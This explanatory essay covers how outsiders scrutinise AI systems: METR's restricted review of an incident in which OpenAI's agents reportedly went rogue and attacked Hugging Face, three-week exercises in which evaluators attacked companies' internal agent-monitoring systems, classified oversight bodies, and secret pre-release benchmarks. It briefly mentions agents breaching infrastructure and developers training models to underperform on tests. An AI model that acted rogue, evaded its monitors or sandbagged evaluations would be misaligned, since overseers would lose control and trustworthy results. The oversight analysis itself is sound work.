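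The redaction statement covers the text of the report, not the evidence that the researchers never received or the questions they could not ask. They relied on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted, and found no sign of redaction. Readers can learn more about the report's limits from its list of excluded topics than from the redaction statement, and the researchers deserve credit for publishing that list.

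### The criticism and OpenAI's reply

Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, told the New York Times that the investigation had covered only a small part of what happened, "and arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether the company was fixing it. His criticism carries some weight because his own chief scientist was one of the three investigators. The article, which The Indian Express ran as *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, also quotes Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group. She argued that AI companies could give inspectors access to their systems, as makers of nuclear and aircraft systems do, even though those makers also care about their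 intellectual property.

OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers in and supported the publication of their report, that the collaboration set an important precedent, and that it would use the lessons to better support future investigations. This doesn't answer the complaint about scope. OpenAI published its own report on the whole two months, but The Indian Express describes it as less detailed than METR's on the week both covered, and the METR team did not see it before publication.

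According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the main omission from OpenAI's report is the prompt that its staff gave the agents. The outsiders' second question was about that prompt, which is a decent argument for involving outsiders even on restrictive terms.

The researchers took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for their analysis. Money may not be the strongest influence on them. METR says its work relies on good relationships with the companies, and admits in a footnote that the fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its findings. Even an honest reviewer has a reason to be polite if they can return only by invitation, and removing that incentive requires a right of access that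 does not depend on the company's goodwill.

### Evaluators who stay

Many of the problems at OpenAI arose because the visit was short and the questions were fixed in advance. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company or agency for a long time, with standing access to its systems and staff. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, proposed embedded third-party evaluators for the companies that build the most advanced models and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

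The closest things to a trial so far have been two shorter exercises, each with a single target. In early 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's list of publications. A METR employee and a Redwood employee later did the same at OpenAI for three weeks and also found new weaknesses. These exercises show that companies will let an outsider attack an internal system, but not that they would let one investigate freely, for example by asking why a training run looked odd.

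An embedded evaluator could see evidence before anyone had decided how to present it. At OpenAI, this would have meant reading logs while the company was still working out what had happened, and without a list of seven questions. The usual worry is that after a year in the same office, the evaluator will start to think like the host. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has faced this problem for decades because it stations resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. It keeps them on its own payroll and moves them to new posts after a few years. Amodei's proposal is voluntary, so a company could presumably still ask an inconvenient evaluator to leave.

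The national audit office could place one of its staff in the city's benefits department. A permanent evaluator for a single model would cost far more than the five-person audit in the sandbox. The post would make more sense in a department that runs dozens of models, or in an agency whose software changes every month.

### Do public agencies do this?

No public agency seems to publish a redacted system card together with a statement from an outsider who has read the full one, though several do part of this. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions released a heavily redacted version of its fairness analysis, but nobody independent vouched for the cuts, so a reader cannot tell whether the missing parts are alarming. The National Physical Laboratory's face-recognition reports come from an outside tester who had the full results, but they cover only a test, not how the police use the system.

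GAO comes closest, though its practice isn't specific to AI. When an agency considers part of a GAO report too sensitive to publish, GAO gives Congress the full report and publishes a shorter version. In the public version, GAO discloses that it omitted material and which agency asked it to, and usually states that the two versions have the same objectives and methods. Readers learn that an independent auditor saw everything, which most redacted documents don't offer, but not necessarily whether the omitted material would change their conclusions.

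Companies may be ahead on this because METR could make the statement a condition of its work. An agency that answers a records request faces no such condition. The law lets it redact what an exemption covers, and a requester who disagrees has to appeal, usually without knowing what was redacted.

The city with the benefit model could improve its public card with almost no extra work, since the auditor in the sandbox has already seen most of the full card. Once the city has chosen its redactions, the auditor could add a statement such as this above the public version: "We have read the full card. None of the eight redactions affects our findings. None of the 11 unnamed inputs records nationality or is a close proxy for it. We did not examine how investigators use the flags." The city should be able to correct factual errors in this statement, but not otherwise edit it or leave it out.

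## Scrutiny of classified AI systems

A public card for the message model would be almost blank, because its purpose, languages and error rates all reveal something about what the agency can intercept. The public therefore depends on a few people whose security clearance lets them read the full version. Some can search an agency's systems themselves, while others see only what the agency brings to a meeting.

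### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House lawyer, published a book in 2025 on the use of AI for secret national security decisions and summarised it in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*. The outer box is secrecy. Classification hides agencies' decisions from outsiders, Congress has few staff with the expertise to check them, and the courts mostly defer to the executive. The inner box is the AI, because its users, and often its programmers, cannot tell why it reached a result.

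Deeks argues that this makes it harder to establish whether the agency acted lawfully, whether it made a good decision, who is to blame for a mistake, and whether the agency can justify its actions. If the message model ranks a warning of an attack so low that analysts never see it, an intelligence committee may never learn that the message existed. If the committee does find out, the analysts can truthfully say that they never saw the message, the engineers that they cannot explain its rank, and the supplier that the agency had retrained the model.

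Secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle than the model's opacity. An examiner with access can measure how often the model buries important messages even without knowing why it does so, just as an auditor can measure the benefit model's flag rates without examining its decision trees. Opacity matters most when someone has to justify a single decision, such as the choice of a target.

Deeks wants Congress to pass a framework law for high-risk national security AI, based on the covert action statute, under which the president approves each covert operation and informs the intelligence committees. Failing that, she would require regular reports, like those Congress already receives on offensive cyber operations. She also proposes a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent staff, and an interagency review of high-risk tools, like the one past presidents set up for targeted killings. Government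 lawyers would give early advice on whether to use an algorithm at all and what data to feed it. She also hopes that allies, US states and technology companies will restrain the government somewhat, since it needs their information or infrastructure.

In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, Patel (2025) accepts the diagnosis but doubts several of the remedies. She co-directs the national security programme at the Brennan Center, a legal research institute. Her best objection is that notices to Congress about covert action or the use of force concern separate events, whereas an AI system may run continuously. The message model makes a few million rankings a night, and nobody would report any one of them as an event. Congress would need to choose triggers, such as a new model version, a new type of data or an error above a certain size. Patel also asks whether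 members and their staff could interpret what they received.

Deeks expects the court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance to ask about a system's training data and error rates. Patel is not convinced that it would, and suggests that Congress require these disclosures. She also suggests that officials review important rulings on AI for release, as they already do with some of the court's opinions. The release of those opinions showed that the government could publish more about long-hidden programmes than people had assumed.

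Some of Patel's other ideas relied on a Biden memorandum of October 2024, which required agencies to list their high-impact national security AI every year and to publish as much of their oversight staff's reports as practicable. President Trump rescinded that memorandum in June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a policy on AI in national security systems that includes reporting requirements. The new memorandum does not require any of those reports to be public.

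### Who can look inside

The House and Senate intelligence committees can hear classified evidence and control the agencies' budgets, but they mostly learn what an agency tells them. In April 2026 a senator introduced a bill (LegiPlex, *US Federal Senate Bill SB4402*, 2026) that would require a report on the use of AI to access "unminimized" surveillance data, meaning data from which the agency has not yet removed or masked Americans' details. The bill is a much narrower version of what Deeks proposes.

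Inspectors general in the intelligence agencies have broader access to records than the committees do, except where an agency head uses the power to halt an audit.

**The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB)** is the closest US equivalent to an outside inspector with a security clearance. It reviews counterterrorism programmes other than covert operations. According to Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, the board can obtain documents, including classified ones, and interview staff at federal agencies. It can also ask the attorney general to subpoena outsiders, including a model's supplier. In 2021 Congress considered clarifying that this access covers training data, tests and models. The board can recommend changes but not require them. At the end of 2023 it had 25 staff, including one identified as a technologist, to cover the whole US counterterrorism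 effort.

The board also lacks a quorum, which requires three of its five members. President Trump dismissed its Democrats in January 2025, and only Beth Williams, who serves part-time, remains. Two of the dismissed members are challenging the decision in court. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that their lawyer told an appeals panel in November 2026 that Congress had meant to keep the board independent of the president. Travis LeBlanc, a dismissed member, explained to Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that a single member cannot issue board reports or guidance. But the staff still publish reports under rules the full board adopted in October 2024.

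The staff's April 2026 report on Section 702, the law that allows warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad, shows how a small software feature can raise a legal question. FBI agents searching the intercepted data could use a dropdown menu to narrow the results to particular participants, some of whom might be Americans. At first nobody regarded this as a separate search. The Justice Department later decided that it was, so the FBI now records and restricts it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026). The same question could arise if the message model learns that messages mentioning a certain American are usually important and moves them up the list, since the agency might then have searched for that person.

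The article, which strongly supports the surveillance programme, also notes that classification rules left the report's section on border vetting somewhat opaque. Senator Ron Wyden, a critic of the programme, dismissed the report as a call by a Trump appointee for more warrantless spying, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The board still criticises agencies. PCLOB's *Events and Press* describes a report which found that the FBI's process for ranking threats lacked rigour and had little effect on where the bureau put its resources. The board's work on AI includes a report on the Transportation Security Administration's use of face recognition at airports.

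**European bodies** rely on national law, because the AI Act excludes national security. In the UK, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner is a senior judge who can require the intelligence agencies to give his office access to their systems. His judicial commissioners must also approve the most intrusive warrants after a minister has signed them. Even with these powers, inspectors can miss serious problems if they don't know where to look. In 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, told the Commissioner that one of its computer systems did not protect intercepted data as the law required, long after its own staff had first noticed the risk.

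The Dutch review committee, the CTIVD, has direct access to the data that the country's two intelligence services process, so it can search the data itself. Dutch law also requires the services to get a minister's permission and another body's prior approval before they use automated analysis of metadata from bulk interception to identify people. The message model might fall outside that rule because it ranks messages by their content. In Norway, parliament elects a committee of seven people, none of them sitting members, which inspects the country's intelligence services on site and can search their computer systems.

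| Body | How it sees a system | Can it stop the system? | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence committees | Briefings, documents and closed hearings | Only through legislation or the budget | Occasional reports |
| US inspectors general | The agency's own records | No, they recommend | Some redacted reports |
| PCLOB | Documents and interviews | No, it recommends | Reports, as far as classification allows |
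| UK Commissioner | Inspections, with access to systems | Judicial commissioners can refuse a warrant | An annual report; the prime minister can cut passages but must tell Parliament if any are missing |
| Dutch committee | Its own searches | Since 2024, for some cyber operations | Reports, often with a secret annex |
| Norwegian committee | Its own searches during inspections | No, it criticises | An annual report to parliament |

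None of these laws was written with language models in mind. They generally concern whether an agency was entitled to collect or search data, and an inspector could determine that fully without learning whether the message model works.

### An inspection of the message model

Suppose the agency's country has a review committee with the Dutch kind of access, and the committee sends one of its own engineers to inspect the message model.

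Reviewers first need security clearance, which takes months. A general clearance is not enough, because the agency keeps knowledge of particular sources in separate compartments and has to admit the reviewer to each one. An agency could delay the inspection at this stage without refusing anything. The committee should therefore keep several engineers cleared, even before it knows what they will inspect.

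The reviewer works in a locked room at the agency, on a terminal with a read-only account on the live ranking database. The reviewer leaves phones outside and keeps notes in the committee's own safe. The account matters more than the room because it lets the reviewer search the database without going through the agency's staff.

The reviewer picks a night at random. The model ranked 3 million messages that night, and analysts read the top 5,000. The reviewer samples 3,900 messages from three parts of the list, shuffles them together, and asks two analysts to mark the important ones without seeing the ranks. At a minute per message, this takes them about 65 hours.

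| Part of the list | Sample | Important messages in the sample | Estimate for the whole part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5,000, which analysts read | 400 | 80 | About 1,000 |
| Next 20,000 | 500 | 10 | About 400 |
| Remaining 2,975,000 | 3,000 | 0 | Anywhere from 0 to about 3,000 |

By the rule of three, the rate in the last row is below about 0.1%, but 0.1% of nearly 3 million messages is still about 3,000. The model may therefore have caught anywhere from 23% of the important messages (1,000 of about 4,400) to 71% (1,000 of 1,400). The analysts would have to read perhaps ten times as many messages to settle the question, so the reviewer needs a different test.

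Analysts sometimes learn from another source, such as a tip from an allied service, that a message matters. The reviewer collects 250 such messages from the past year and looks up how the model ranked each one on the night it arrived. The model put 190 of them (76%, with a margin of about 5 points) in the top 5,000. In one language it put only 12 of 40 there, compared with 178 of 210 in all the others. This test has its own bias, since messages that somebody else noticed may be easier to spot than those that nobody did. But it uses the agency's real targets, which no stand-in built from public messages can do.

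The reviewer next checks the logs, taking 100 finished intelligence reports that cite an intercepted message and looking for each message in the ranking log. Seven are missing, all from two weeks in March when the log had stopped recording after a model update. The reviewer also checks the 400 sampled messages that analysts read. Six were between a lawyer and a client, which the law in this country specially protects, and two of those had no record of the required permission.

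The reviewer also asks for the supplier's training data, but the agency never received it, and the committee's powers do not extend to the supplier.

The classified report goes to the minister and to the parliamentary committee that handles intelligence. The agency may correct factual errors and propose cuts to the public summary, but it must give a reason for each one.

| Finding | Classified report | Public summary |
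|---|---|---|
| Important messages found | 190 of 250 | "About three quarters in our test" |
| Weak language | Its name, and 12 of 40 | "Much worse in at least one language" |
| Gap in the logs | Dates and cause | The same |
| Lawyers' messages | Two of six without permission, with case details | "Two of six without permission" |
| Supplier's training data | Not seen | The same |

The agency has a good reason to withhold the name of the language, because its speakers would learn that the agency often misses their messages. It has a weaker reason to withhold the 76% figure. The figure might help a target estimate the chance of being overheard, but the target would still not know whether the agency had intercepted the message. Disclosing the gap in the logs would only embarrass the agency, so the summary should report it in full.

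Readers cannot check any of this, and the committee cannot show them the evidence. But the committee can return in six months and publish whether the agency has repaired the log and whether the weak language has improved. If the summary also gives the number of cuts that the agency demanded and the committee opposed, readers could see whether these disputes are becoming more common, even when the passages stay secret.

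### Testing a vendor's model before release

Governments also test AI in classified settings, and people can easily mistake these tests for scrutiny of the government. When a security agency tests a company's new model, it is examining the company, and a passing result does not show whether an agency later uses the model lawfully or well.

| | Government tests a vendor's model | Agency tests its own system | Cleared outsider examines the agency's use |
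|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The NSA's benchmark under Executive Order 14409 | The testing methods required by NSPM-11 | The inspection above |
| Typical question | Could the model carry out a serious cyberattack? | Does the system work reliably on its mission? | Is the use lawful, and what does the system miss? |
| Would it find the message model's weak language? | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| Who controls publication? | The government | The agency | The outsider, within classification rules |

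President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The full text is in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it concerns defending government computers, but Section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up a testing scheme for the most advanced models:

1. Several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), develop a classified benchmark of a model's ability to carry out cyber operations.
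2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose together which partners get the model early.

The 30 days therefore end at the early release to chosen partners, although some accounts say they end at the public release. Under the order, the section also cannot be read as authorising compulsory licensing or prior approval. The NSA is an intelligence agency that may want to use the models it tests, so it is not a neutral examiner. In August 2026 its deputy director told an audience that the agency wants access to all models, but did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’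 AI models, top official says*).

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, describes the scheme as only partly voluntary. In the eight weeks after the order, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks before releasing it more widely. About 100 organisations had early access by August, but nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. The White House said it would keep the framework secret.

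### The case for a secret benchmark

Hickok (2026), a critic of the scheme, acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that there is a good reason to classify the test questions, since an adversary with the benchmark could work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. The usual argument for withholding test data also applies, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and avoid being covered.

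Neither argument covers the rest of the scheme. Hickok points out that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give GAO a role. Staff without a clearance may not learn how a model scored, even if they work for its developer or handle security at a company that runs critical infrastructure. She also compares the scheme with drug approval and vehicle safety, where the government publishes its criteria and keeps records that courts and journalists can eventually examine.

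De Mooy makes a more practical proposal, modeled on export controls. The government has for decades published the thresholds at which those controls apply, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods secret. She would have it do the same for AI by publishing the types of capability that trigger a review, how long a review can last, and yearly statistics on the models reviewed and the outcomes. Developers could then predict whether a model would be reviewed, and could appeal. She acknowledges that a company can design a model to fall just below a numerical threshold, such as the amount of computing used in training. She therefore treats the threshold as a screen and would add tests of dangerous capabilities.

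Groups that disagree about regulation also objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, complained in August that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work", according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, expected the closed process to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. The first group worries about harm to the public and the second about harm to companies. De Mooy's published triggers and deadlines would answer part of both complaints, and publishing how many models the NSA reviewed would not help attackers.

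### Commercial models on classified networks

Companies' models are moving onto the networks where the message model would run. At the start of May 2026, the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) announced agreements with eight AI companies, including SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and NVIDIA, to put their technology on classified networks, according to GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*.

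Deeks hoped that technology companies might restrain the government, but Patel thought this unlikely because the companies were lobbying hard for national security work. Anthropic tried to impose such a restraint in February 2026, when it insisted during contract negotiations that the Defense Department not use its Claude models to govern autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI, and declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that many agencies still used Claude and that the dispute was in federal court.

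By May, officials were circulating draft policy language on the government's right to use the technology it buys without outside conditions, according to *White House weighs reining in contractors’ control over how agencies use AI* (Government Executive, 2026). The June memorandum, NSPM-11, made part of this policy. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though agency heads can grant waivers for up to a year.

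NSPM-11 does not mention **monitoring by developers**. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. It does not specify who should have that ability, though the context suggests the government. A developer's access to monitoring data for a particular model therefore depends on its contract. On a network cut off from the internet, the developer would receive no logs unless the contract gave its cleared staff access on site.

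AI companies normally monitor how customers use their models, which lets them spot misuse and faults. On a classified network, the agency may be the only one that sees a fault. Suppose a supplier's engineers discover that a model version misreads negations in one language. They can warn every commercial customer and check the logs for harm. They could also warn the agency using the message model, but would not learn whether the model had buried any messages as a result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* similarly notes that classified settings may reduce some risks, but that a failure inside a military workflow can still spread quickly.

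The government has a reasonable argument that a commander cannot depend on a tool that a company might withdraw in the middle of an operation, and that the company could learn a great deal about military plans from detailed usage logs. But the government can ban remote switches without banning reporting. A contract could let cleared supplier staff read error reports on the premises, and require the agency to report serious faults to its inspector general and, without the operational details, to the supplier. That would also give a cleared reviewer a second set of records to compare with the agency's own.

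NSPM-11 prohibits using AI for unlawful surveillance and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for following that rule. The privacy group EPIC calls such language lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

### The testing centre stops publishing

CAISSI, the Commerce Department centre that signed the agreement with OpenMined, was until 2026 the main public source of US government test results on AI models. It tests vendors' models, but an auditor of the message model could still use its results to find known weaknesses in the model the agency had bought.

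The centre is small. Its funding was $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts this at about one-eighth of the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute has almost six times the centre's funding and more than three times its staff. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to establish the centre in law would provide $20 million a year, though he thinks it needs closer to $100 million.

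Its leadership and reporting line changed repeatedly during 2026:

- **April:** The White House removed the new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days.
- **May:** The Commerce Department took the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI off its website without explanation.
- **June:** Officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409, according to people who spoke for Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.
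- **October:** CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing the news site The Information, reported a plan for three senior officials of the centre to report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser.
- **November:** Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

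Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has doubled as acting director. Much of this account comes from anonymous sources, but the lack of a permanent director and of new public assessments is plain to see. (The benchmark that Scale AI published with the centre in October is a set of tests, not the government's findings about a model.)

The halt to publication also continued after its stated reason had lapsed. The order's 60 days for building the scheme ended on 1 August. Members of Congress began asking that month why the reports had stopped, and the centre was still not publishing in November.

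Some people think that moving closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps money. A White House official told The Information that the centre needed to be nearer to where the administration makes its AI decisions. The centre had lacked influence. According to Transformer, it apparently tested Anthropic's models days before the government forced them offline in June, but its results seem to have had little effect on the decision. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry or the administration. The reports were the best protection against that, because readers could compare them with officials' claims.

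The British institute shows that a government tester can do sensitive work and still publish. It too works on dangerous cyber capabilities, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, has served as its interim director. Yet it released its findings on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks within weeks of the model's launch.
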